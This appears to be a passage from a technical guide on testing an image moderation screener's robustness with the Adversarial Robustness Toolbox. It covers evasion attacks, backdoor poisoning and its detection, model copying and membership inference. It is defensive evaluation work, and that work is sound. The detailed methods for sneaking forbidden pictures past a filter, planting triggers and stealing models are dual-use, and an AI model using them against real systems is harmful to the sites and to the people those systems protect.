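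Direct measurements contradict the linear explanation of FGSM's success. A common type of neural network is linear within small regions and bends where they meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ordinary inputs and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, with significantly more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM's success is therefore weaker support for the linear explanation than it first seemed. The gradient at the original picture can also be a poor guide by the end of the step, so a tester learns little about a picture when FGSM fails on it.

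### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient as it goes. It has four steps:

1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point and move every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Return any value that has moved beyond the budget to the budget's limit, and any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. This is the projection.
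4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, by default 100 times in ART.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, C(x)))\big).$$

Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value reaches 108 after four rounds. The fifth round takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient's sign then changes because other pixels have changed, the next round lowers the value to 106, a correction that single-step FGSM cannot make.

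ART's default step is 0.1, more than three times the site's whole budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). A tester who changes the budget but not the step would get a poor attack, because every move would overshoot and the projection would set every colour value to its upper or lower limit. PGD could never reach the values in between. If the step is too small, the attack may run out of rounds before it reaches the edge of the budget. A step of 2/255 with 100 rounds avoids both problems.

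Random restarts repeat the attack from different starting points within the budget. They help because PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point and can get stuck at a local maximum when a higher one is nearby. With ten restarts, the tester counts a picture as broken if any of the ten runs changes its label, and the test takes ten times as much computation.

By default, ART's PGD starts at the original picture instead of a random point near it. Nicolae and colleagues describe the basic iterative method, an older attack, as PGD with the same measure of perturbation size and no random start. The two have the same default settings in ART, so a tester who runs both with those settings runs the same attack twice.

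### What AutoAttack combines

A tester can weaken PGD by choosing a bad step size, and may not notice because the reported accuracy goes up. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove such choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that stay fixed across models and datasets:

- Auto-PGD with the usual training loss (cross-entropy). It adjusts its own step size during the run and uses no restarts.
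- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine other labels in turn. A logit is a model's raw score for a label. DLR compares the gaps between logits, so multiplying all of them by 100 does not affect it, whereas the same change can shrink the cross-entropy gradient almost to zero.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine other labels.
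- Square, a black-box attack, with 5,000 queries per picture.

This recipe does not fit the upload screener, which has only two labels. An attack has one other label to aim at instead of nine, and DLR cannot be calculated because its formula uses the third-highest logit. The site could instead run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and several restarts, then Square, then the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly reduces the gap between the two logits. ART's version of Carlini–Wagner that measures the largest change to any colour value has no setting to limit that change, so the tester must discard results above 8/255.

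The name "AutoAttack" in a report also needs checking, because ART's version differs from the published one. By default, ART's version runs PGD, Auto-PGD with both losses, DeepFool and Square. DeepFool replaces FAB and, like FAB, searches for a nearby point where the label changes. ART's version runs only untargeted attacks unless the tester asks for more, and the tester can supply a different list of attacks. A result from the default list is useful, but it isn't directly comparable with a published AutoAttack score.

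### Attacks that use only scores or labels

Square needs the model's scores but not its gradients. It shifts the colours in a random square block of the picture by the full budget, submits the result and keeps the change only if the scores move towards the wrong label. The blocks start large and shrink during the attack. When run on its own, ART's Square stops after 100 rounds by default, compared with 5,000 queries in AutoAttack, so a tester should raise that limit before treating a failed attack as evidence that the model is robust.

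HopSkipJump needs only the final label, which makes it the closest match to an uploader who sees only "block" or "pass". It starts with a picture that the screener passes, such as random noise, and moves it towards the forbidden picture until the label is about to change to "block". At that boundary, it submits many slightly different copies. It uses the pattern of blocks and passes to work out which way the boundary faces, then finds a point on the boundary closer to the forbidden picture and repeats these steps from there.

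HopSkipJump starts with a picture that the classifier accepts and uses its queries to make that picture look more like the forbidden one. Because the picture is accepted from the start, a tester who counts every result as a success would report a success rate near 100% against almost any model. The tester must count only results in which no colour value differs from the forbidden picture's by more than 8/255. This requires changing the attack's default distance measure from straight-line distance to the largest change in any colour value.

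| Attack | Needs | Work per picture at ART's defaults | Stays within a set budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | 1 gradient | Yes |
| PGD | Gradients | 100 gradients | Yes |
| Auto-PGD | Gradients | Up to 500 gradients (5 starts) | Yes |
| Square | Scores | About 100 queries | Yes |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | At least 5,000 queries | No |

At 5,000 queries per picture, HopSkipJump would need at least five million queries for the whole test set, which is feasible on the site's own copy of the model. An uploader who sent 5,000 versions of one picture to the live site would be easy to notice, so upload limits are a defence against this attack, though not against someone with a leaked copy of the model.

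Black-box attacks are worth running even though the site's threat model gives the attacker full access. They don't rely on gradients, so they can fool the classifier on pictures where PGD fails because gradient masking has made the gradients useless.

### Combining the results for each picture

Suppose the tester runs PGD and Square at 8/255. Of the 940 pictures that the screener blocked without an attack, PGD gets 300 past the screener and Square gets 280 past it. Robust accuracy is 64% under PGD alone and 66% under Square alone. But the two attacks succeed on partly different pictures, and together they get 390 past the screener.

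| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Passed before any attack | 60 |
| Broken by both attacks | 190 |
| Broken by A only | 110 |
| Broken by B only | 90 |
| Still blocked under both attacks | 550 |

Robust accuracy is 55%, because the screener still blocks 550 of the 1,000 pictures no matter which attack the tester uses on them. An attacker with both tools would use whichever one works on each picture. Reporting 64%, or the two scores' average of 65%, assumes an attacker who uses only one tool.

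The two separate scores do not determine the combined robust accuracy. It would be 64% if B had broken only pictures that A also broke, and 36% if the two had broken no pictures in common. The tester must therefore keep the result for every picture. The AutoAttack paper takes the worst case over all its attacks because different attacks can produce similar scores and still succeed on different inputs.

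Running the attacks in sequence saves time. After A has broken 300 pictures, the tester needs to run B only on the remaining 640, where it breaks another 90. The combined result is the same as running both attacks on every picture, but 90 out of 640 is not a fair measure of B's strength, because A has already removed the easier pictures.

The 60 forbidden pictures that the screener passed before any attack can inflate its measured accuracy. ART's documentation advises testers not to supply the true labels when they create untargeted attacks. Without those labels, ART moves each picture away from the model's current label, so it pushes a wrongly passed picture towards "block", the correct answer. A tester who only measures accuracy on the altered pictures could count up to 60 of these as successes and report as much as 61%. They should count as failures, because the attacker can upload them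 unchanged.

The choice of denominator also changes the score. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* calculates "robust" performance over all the pictures and "adversarial" performance over only those the model classified correctly before the attack. The screener's adversarial accuracy is 550 out of 940, or 58.5%. Both figures are legitimate, but two vendors' scores are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

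At 55%, the screener appears to meet the site's 50% pass mark. With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the margin. Untried attacks are a bigger concern. Adding an attack can lower the combined score but never raise it, and the screener would fail if a third attack broke another 51 pictures. A bug in the attack code could also have hidden that many failures.

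### Reporting several budgets

A single budget hides how quickly the screener's performance declines. The tester therefore repeats the attacks at other budgets and gets these results:

| Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 94% |
| 2/255 | 87% |
| 4/255 | 76% |
| 8/255 | 55% |
| 16/255 | 19% |

The screener's robust accuracy falls 36 points between 8/255 and 16/255. If the decline is roughly even, a budget just above 9/255 would bring it down to 50%. The site chose 8/255 as a reasonable limit on what an attacker would do, but an attacker could use 10/255. The pass therefore depends heavily on a choice the site could easily have made differently.

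Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a picture broken at the smaller budget must also count as broken at the larger one, even if the attack at 8/255 fails on it. Before counting any picture as broken, the tester should round the altered version to whole colour values, as in an ordinary image file, and classify it again.

The report should list every attack with its step size, number of rounds and restarts. HEART's tutorial runs AutoAttack several times, changing only the maximum number of rounds. This is an easy way to learn whether more computing time would fool the classifier on more pictures. Nicolae and colleagues also ask users to publish the ART version, because they promise consistent benchmark results only while the first two numbers of the version stay the same. Results might differ between 1.18 and 1.19, for example. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists two new evasion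 attacks and a change to how AutoAttack runs attacks in parallel.

### Measuring the distance to failure

Robust accuracy depends on the budget, but ART also has measures of how far an input is from being misclassified. Its empirical robustness measure averages the relative size of the changes that one attack needed:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\|x_{\text{adv},i} - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

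The set $I$ contains only the inputs on which the attack succeeded. When size is measured by the largest value, the smallest successful change in the three-feature example is about 0.057. The largest feature is 0.6, so the relative change is about 0.095.

Empirical robustness tends to overstate how much an attacker must change an input to make a classifier fail, because the attack used to measure it might have missed a smaller change. A weaker attack can make the overstatement larger. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* documentation nevertheless describes the metric as equivalent to the minimal change that an attacker must make.

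Because empirical robustness leaves out failed attacks, a model that resists more attacks can score lower. Suppose an attack fools one model on two test pictures with relative changes of 0.01 and 0.09, giving an average of 0.05. A second model is also fooled on the first picture by a change of 0.01, but the attack fails on the second picture. The second model's empirical robustness is only 0.01, although it did as well on the first picture and better on the second. Comparing models with this measure therefore also requires knowing how many attacks succeeded.

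CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the distance without running an attack. It takes the gap between the model's score for its current label and its score for another label. Dividing this gap by the maximum rate at which any change to the input can close it gives a distance within which the label cannot change. In the three-feature example, the gap is 0.2 and the maximum rate is 3.5, so the distance is $0.2/3.5 \approx 0.057$, which matches the true distance.

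A neural network's rate varies from place to place, and nobody can usually calculate its maximum. CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

1. Choose a radius $R$ around the picture and draw batches of random points within it.
2. At each point, calculate how steeply the gap can change, and keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima and use it to estimate the largest rate anywhere in the region, $\hat{\mu}$.
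4. Divide the gap by $\hat{\mu}$. If the answer exceeds $R$, report $R$ instead, because the estimate may not apply any further out.

For an untargeted attack, the tester repeats this for every other label and takes the lowest score. CLEVER does not depend on the strength of any particular attack, so it is useful when the tester suspects that all the attacks were weak. But the score is an estimate rather than a guarantee, and it can be too high because the random points may all miss a small steep region that an attacker would find by following the gradient. For example, if a picture's CLEVER score is 0.04 (about 10/255) and PGD flips its label with a change of 6/255, the score is too high.

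### Certified robustness

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label, including changes that nobody has tried. The three-feature model has such a proof for $e = 0.05$, because its score cannot fall by more than $3.5e$ and so stays at or above 0.025 for every permitted input.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox overview lists several ways to certify larger models. Interval methods replace each colour value with a range, such as 92 to 108, and calculate the range of possible results after each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for "block" is above the highest possible score for "pass", the picture is certified.

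These ranges can be much too wide. If a network calculates $x - x$ for a value between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but an interval method that treats the two copies of $x$ separately gives a range from $-1$ to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a picture that no attack could break. ART's DeepZ method gets tighter ranges by tracking some of the ways values depend on each other, but needs more computation. ART also includes training methods that make networks easier to certify. For models built from decision trees, a separate verifier returns an average bound on the distance to failure and an error rate at a chosen budget.

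Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. A large enough majority guarantees that changes to the picture within a certain distance won't alter the result, although the guarantee is statistical because it relies on a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee covers only the voting system, so the site would have to deploy that system instead of the original model to benefit.

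That guarantee uses straight-line distance, while the site limits the change to each colour value separately. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 moves the picture a straight-line distance of about 12.2. The guarantee would have to reach that far to cover every change the site allows, and smoothing usually falls well short of that on pictures of this size.

Each successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, and each certificate proves that one is safe, so together they give an upper and a lower limit on the true robust accuracy. Suppose an interval method certifies 310 of the 1,000 forbidden pictures at 8/255. The screener's true robust accuracy is then between 31% and 55%. Another 240 pictures have been neither successfully attacked nor certified, and at least 190 of them must be safe for the screener to meet its pass mark.

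## Testing for poisoned data, model copying and privacy leaks

The screener's robust accuracy of 55% covers only attackers who alter the pictures they upload. The site might also retrain its screener on old uploads, some of them private, and show every uploader the verdict. An attacker could then poison the training data, use the verdicts to copy the model, or find out whose pictures it was trained on. ART has attacks for all three, but most of them don't return a score, so the tester has to compute one from their output.

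| Attack | Tester supplies | ART returns | Tester then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training pictures, a trigger and a target label | Poisoned pictures with their labels | Ordinary accuracy and the trigger's success after retraining |
| Extraction | The wrapped model, pictures to submit and a model to train | A trained copy | Agreement with the original at each number of queries |
| Membership inference | The wrapped model, records it trained on and records it did not | A guess for each record | Correct and false accusations |

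### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen label whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small symbol in the corner. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. To plant a backdoor in a test copy of the screener, the tester adds the symbol to forbidden pictures, labels them "pass", mixes them into the training set and retrains the model. The basic attack documented in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* module takes a function that adds the trigger, and it returns the altered pictures with their new labels.

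An attacker needs both high accuracy on ordinary inputs and a high success rate on inputs with the trigger, as eCampusOntario's open textbook points out. A model that fails on ordinary pictures would never reach release. The tester therefore measures both, and trains a second model on clean data for comparison. Here are invented results for 1,000 forbidden test pictures, after 600 poisoned pictures joined 20,000 harmless ones in the "pass" class:

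| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forbidden pictures blocked | 94% | 93% |
| Same pictures with the symbol passed | 7% | 88% |

The one-point drop in ordinary accuracy is within sampling error, so the site's usual tests would miss the backdoor. The clean model is needed for comparison because a symbol can make a screener pass a picture simply by covering part of it. That effect is small here, since the clean model passes 6% of the pictures without the symbol and 7% with it.

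These figures measure how easily someone could plant this backdoor through the site's training process, not whether the live screener already has one. They depend on the amount of poison, so the tester should try several amounts. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) could not plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier when poisoned pictures made up 10% or less of the target class, but succeeded with 15%.

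The basic attack assumes that the attacker controls the labels. If the site's moderators labelled every upload, they would probably notice forbidden pictures in the "pass" pile. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry note in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* that even fairly simple filtering can catch such mislabelled samples. Their alternative, which ART includes, alters pictures that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. By default, ART alters a third of the target class and can change each colour value by up to 0.3, which is generous to the attacker. The tester should reduce both settings to what an uploader could manage unnoticed.

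### Searching the training data for poison

Activation clustering looks for poison that somebody else may have planted. It needs the trained model and its full training set, but no trusted data and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that a poisoned network can reach the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign with a sticker. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that a layer of the network passes on. The method has five steps:

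1. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the samples by the label that the network gives them.
3. Compress each sample's activations to a few numbers. Chen and colleagues used ten.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts similar samples together.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

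On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from legitimate samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method was 100% accurate on traffic signs and film reviews. These datasets are small and simple, and the triggers were conspicuous: a patch of inverted pixels, an imitation sticky note and a made-up signature.

Step 5 is hard because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues got their best results by removing one cluster, retraining the network without it and using the new network to classify the removed samples. Most should get their training label if they are legitimate, or the label of the class they came from if they are poisoned. The score is the number that get their training label divided by the number that get the most common other label. Every poisoned class scored 0.13 or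 less and every clean one at least 3.5, so the suggested threshold of 1 separated them.

Retraining takes more computation than the other checks, but they are less reliable. One flags a class if its clusters differ greatly in size, and another flags it if the two clusters fit the data well. When 30% of the warning signs were poisoned, the class split 29% to 71%, but a clean class of handwritten fours split 30% to 70%. The measure of fit was 0.09 for the warning signs with or without poisoned examples. Nicolae and colleagues list cluster size, distance and cohesiveness among the analyses in ART 1.0.0 but do not mention retraining. Testers who report that activation clustering found nothing should therefore state which analysis they used.

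### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Later tests on harder data had much worse results. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates poisoned from clean samples poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), the clustering step caught none of the poisoned samples in CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. The paper also tested spectral signatures, a method that flags samples lying unusually far along the main direction in which activations vary. It ranked a poisoned sample above a clean one about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

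The paper links clustering's failure to a rule about the smaller cluster but does not explain why spectral signatures failed. Such a rule can fail even at a poisoning rate that sounds low. If an attacker adds 5,000 poisoned pictures to one class in a training set of ten classes with 5,000 pictures each, the poison makes up only 9% of the whole set but half of that class, so neither cluster is suspiciously small.

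Spectral signatures also did badly on tables. *CatBack* (2025) introduced a backdoor for tabular data and reported that the method failed to detect or remove the poisoned rows in more than 75% of cases. The researchers had an interest in showing that their attack was stealthy, and better settings might have caught more. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings for models of program code were not the best in over two-thirds of attack scenarios. But this doesn't help the site much, since it would have to choose its settings without knowing the attack.

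The site could also guess at triggers, add each one to forbidden pictures and see whether the screener lets them through, but there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A black-and-white square of 5 by 5 pixels has about 34 million possible patterns and fits in 48,400 places on the screener's pictures. A wrong guess might work if it closely resembles the real trigger, but if the screener blocks every picture, the test rules out only the triggers tried and others like them.

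If the site buys its screener, it may not get the training data, which activation clustering requires. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who could corrupt data but not control training, whereas a dishonest supplier could do both. ART includes an attack for this situation, adversarial embedding, which trains the network to produce similar activations for poisoned and ordinary samples.

Clean training data does not guarantee a model without backdoors either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that worked on models nobody had poisoned. Activation clustering gave similar scores to sets of pictures with and without those triggers.

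The tester can at least measure how well a detector works on poison they planted themselves. For the 600 pictures above, they know exactly which ones the detector should flag. Armory, a test harness that uses ART's attacks, includes a "perfect filter" that removes only the poisoned samples, as a comparison. If the trigger still gets 88% of forbidden pictures through after the real detector has run, but only 7% after the perfect filter, the detector has had no effect. A good result would be evidence only that the detector works on triggers like the planted one.

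### Copying the model through its answers

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.extraction* documentation lists three attacks. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets both train a copy of the target model on its outputs, and Knockoff Nets can also choose queries based on earlier outputs. Functionally equivalent extraction works only on networks with two fully connected layers, so it does not suit most image classifiers. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets submit one query by default. A tester who forgets to raise that number will get a useless copy and may conclude that the model is hard to steal.

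ART returns the copy without a score. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, recommend reporting both its accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ is the copy, and the term in the sum is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants a working product, while fidelity matters to someone who wants to know which forbidden pictures will get through, because a faithful copy also reproduces the screener's mistakes.

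The choice of test pictures can make fidelity meaningless. If the screener passes 98% of live uploads, a "copy" that passes everything has 98% fidelity and has learned nothing. The tester should use equal numbers of pictures that the screener blocks and passes, none of which the attack used as queries. On such a set, with invented results and a screener that is itself 95% accurate, the report might look like this:

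| Queries | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 94% |

A copy with 94% fidelity would be much more alarming if it took 1,000 uploads than if it took 100,000. If each account is limited to 100 uploads a day, 100,000 uploads would take one account almost three years but 100 accounts only ten days. The site's operators can use the table to judge whether their limits are strict enough. The upload count should include any pictures the attacker submits to check the copy's progress.

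Published attacks are a poor guide to the risk of model copying. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that most experiments used up to 50,000 queries, while attacks without real pictures often needed millions. They cite a survey of deployed systems in which most models could not be queried from outside and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, though unlimited access was the second most common answer. The papers also made such different assumptions about the attacker that at most 11 of the 47 could be compared with one another. An attacker can make a better copy by using pictures similar to the original training data, seeing scores instead of labels, or starting from a pre-trained model. A vendor's extraction result needs to include all three details and the query count.

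The tester can also measure how much a copy helps with evasion by building adversarial examples against the copy, within the budget of 8/255, and counting how many also fool the screener. Oliynyk and colleagues found budgets ranging from 0.01 to 0.9 in papers that reported this measure, so the published rates are not comparable.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. It can work because models often fit their training records more closely than new ones. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* documentation, the tester gives the main attack some records from the training set (members) and some from outside it (non-members). The attack trains a small model to distinguish the two groups using the target model's outputs, then predicts whether other records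 are members. The tester should score the attack only on records it has not seen, and both groups should come from the same source. If all the members date from 2024 and the non-members from 2026, the attack may just learn to recognise the year.

Real attackers rarely have a list of known members. They can instead use their own data to train shadow models, which imitate the target, and learn from them how to tell members from non-members. ART can also train shadow models.

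The simplest attack in ART labels a record as training data whenever the target model classifies it correctly. Suppose a medical model correctly classifies 99% of its training records (members) and 94% of other records (non-members). The table compares that attack with a more selective one, on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

| | Accuses every correctly classified record | Accuses only when very confident |
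|---|---|---|
| Members accused | 9,900 | 100 |
| Non-members accused | 9,400 | 10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.5% | 50.45% |
| Share of accusations that are right | 51% | 91% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members that the attack accuses and the share of non-members that it leaves alone. For the selective attack, that is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{100}{10{,}000} + \frac{9{,}990}{10{,}000}\right) = 50.45\%.$$

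Guessing would score 50%, so a report that gave only this figure would make the model look private. But 100 of the 110 people the attack names as members were in the training set. If everyone in that set had the same disease, the attacker would learn the diagnosis of those 100 people with little doubt. The score is still low because the attack misses the other 9,900 members, and each counts as a mistake. The simpler attack has a higher balanced accuracy but is almost harmless, because the people it names are only slightly more likely than not to be members.

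The 91% figure assumes that half of the candidates are members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, about 9% of those the attack flagged as members would be members. The tester should therefore report the two rates that do not depend on this mix, which are the 1% of members the attack correctly flags and the 0.1% of non-members it wrongly flags.

ART's settings can lead a tester away from this measurement. One of its attacks needs only the target model's labels and classes a record as a member if the record must be altered a lot before the model changes its label. When the tester supplies known members and non-members, ART picks the threshold with the highest accuracy, which may not be the one that identifies members most reliably. For the main attack, the tester can request probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, then set a threshold that wrongly classes only one non-member in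 1,000 as a member.

ART also has attacks that recover information about the records themselves. Its *attribute inference* documentation describes attacks that guess one hidden feature of a record, such as a patient's smoking status, from the others. The tester should compare the result with guesses made without the target model. If age and occupation alone predict smoking status correctly 70% of the time, an attack that scores 72% has gained very little from the model. ART's *model inversion* documentation describes an attack that uses the model's gradients to construct an input typical of a class. For a face recogniser with one class per person, that input may resemble someone's face. For the upload screener, whose "block" class covers thousands of unrelated pictures, it would probably resemble none of them.

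## Checking whether a good score reflects a weak test

The upload screener scored 55% because neither PGD nor Square could get 550 of the pictures past it. For each of the 240 without a certificate, either no change within 8/255 works or both attacks missed one that does, and the score is the same either way.

### How an attack can fail on a weak model

The best-known cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Suppose the site rounded every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying a picture. Most tiny changes would disappear in the rounding, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and PGD would have no direction to follow. The screener would still be easy to attack, because rounding enlarges some small changes. Raising a value by 8, from 106 to 114, raises the rounded value by 32, from 96 to 128.

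A poor loss function can also produce a zero gradient. For a model with two labels, let $g$ be the gap between the score for the correct label and the score for the other one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

At $g=5$ the slope is about $-0.007$. At $g=110$ it is about $-10^{-48}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when the slope is small, but the sign of zero is zero, so its steps then leave the picture unchanged.

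An attack with too few steps may not use its whole budget. If each step changes a colour value by at most 2/255, a tester who cuts PGD from 100 steps to three to save time can change each value by at most 6/255, even if the budget allows more.

Randomness causes a different problem. If the site crops each upload at random, a gradient for one crop may be wrong for the next, so the tester has to average gradients over many crops. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, measured this effect by sending each query at random to one of three networks with different designs. PGD cut accuracy to an average of 30% when it attacked the networks separately, but only to 64% against the random mixture. AutoAttack's gradient attacks with averaging, followed by Square, cut the mixture's accuracy to 29%. They also warn that randomness can be accidental.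 A PyTorch model left in training mode may keep using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

Sometimes the tester attacks the wrong target. For example, if the wrapper leaves out the site's compression step, the score measures resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. The attack code also sometimes has a bug.

### Published defences that later attacks broke

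*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness but offered no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' developers had chosen.

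The attacks used three techniques:

- When a step $g$ in the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally to get predictions but replaces it with a smooth approximation to calculate gradients. A step that cleans up a picture usually changes it only slightly, so the simplest approximation is to ignore it: $\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)$ at $z = g(x)$.
- When the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
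- When the defence runs a long loop of calculations on each picture, gradients can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker then searches only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged.

For four of the defences, the developers' results can be set beside the new ones:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each colour value as a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
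| Clean each picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Resize and pad each picture at random | ImageNet, a large set of photographs | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuild each picture from altered or borrowed parts | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |

The developers could have spotted the problem with the colour encoding in their own results. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. Adversarial examples built against a different model cut accuracy to 67%, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The attack by Athalye and colleagues cut it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% at the same perturbation budget, so adding the encoding made the model weaker.

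The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered a stronger attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging over those choices was enough to break the defence. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and their developers' claims were consistent with the results of the new attacks.

Defence developers responded by testing their own work with adaptive attacks, but their tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences, all of whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The result shows that a developer's own adaptive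 test is weak evidence that a defence works, even after peer review. It does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate a range of strategies.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year, takes nearly the opposite approach by using fixed attacks and settings. It now supplies the scores for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Boytsov and colleagues credit Croce and Hein with showing that AutoAttack works even against complicated randomised defences, but they also point out that it had overestimated the accuracy of several of the models whose accuracy Tramèr's team reduced to nearly zero.

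Boytsov's team then built a model that fools most of AutoAttack. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the new part, very gently, for at most one pass through the data. Nothing in the model was random or lacked a gradient. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, one such model had these results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and five restarts | 88% |
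| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% |
| Square | 1% |
| PGD with gradients that bypass the denoiser | 0% |

Square makes AutoAttack effective here, but it was much less effective when the team combined three such models and sent each query to one at random. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the best combination kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square, but only 18.2% under an attack built against the classifiers alone. AutoAttack warns users when it detects randomness, but the message is easy to miss, and the version it recommends for randomised models leaves out Square.

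The experiment covers one family of models, and RobustBench does not accept randomised models. The experiment shows that AutoAttack can be wrong by more than 70 percentage points, but not how often that happens with models that weren't built to mask gradients.

No defence is fully satisfactory yet. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not protect against kinds of change not covered in training. A vendor who claims high robustness with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is claiming something that a decade of research has not achieved, so a weak test is the more likely explanation.

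### The same attack in different libraries

Two libraries can get very different results from attacks with the same name. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries, including ART, and from the attacks' original developers. They tested them on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. They left nearly all settings at their defaults and allowed 2,000 queries per picture, counting each prediction and each gradient calculation as a query.

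Their main measure, optimality, compares each implementation with an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest successful change any implementation found for each picture. As the budget grows, accuracy falls, and a stronger attack leaves a smaller area under that curve:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0 - A}{A_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $A_0$ is the area if accuracy never fell, $A$ is the area under the attack being scored, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the area under the best attack. With areas of 9, 4.5 and 3, for example, optimality is $(9 - 4.5)/(9 - 3) = 4.5/6 = 75\%$. Optimality is a different measure from robust accuracy, so a loss of 20 points of optimality does not mean that a tester's robust accuracy is 20 points too high.

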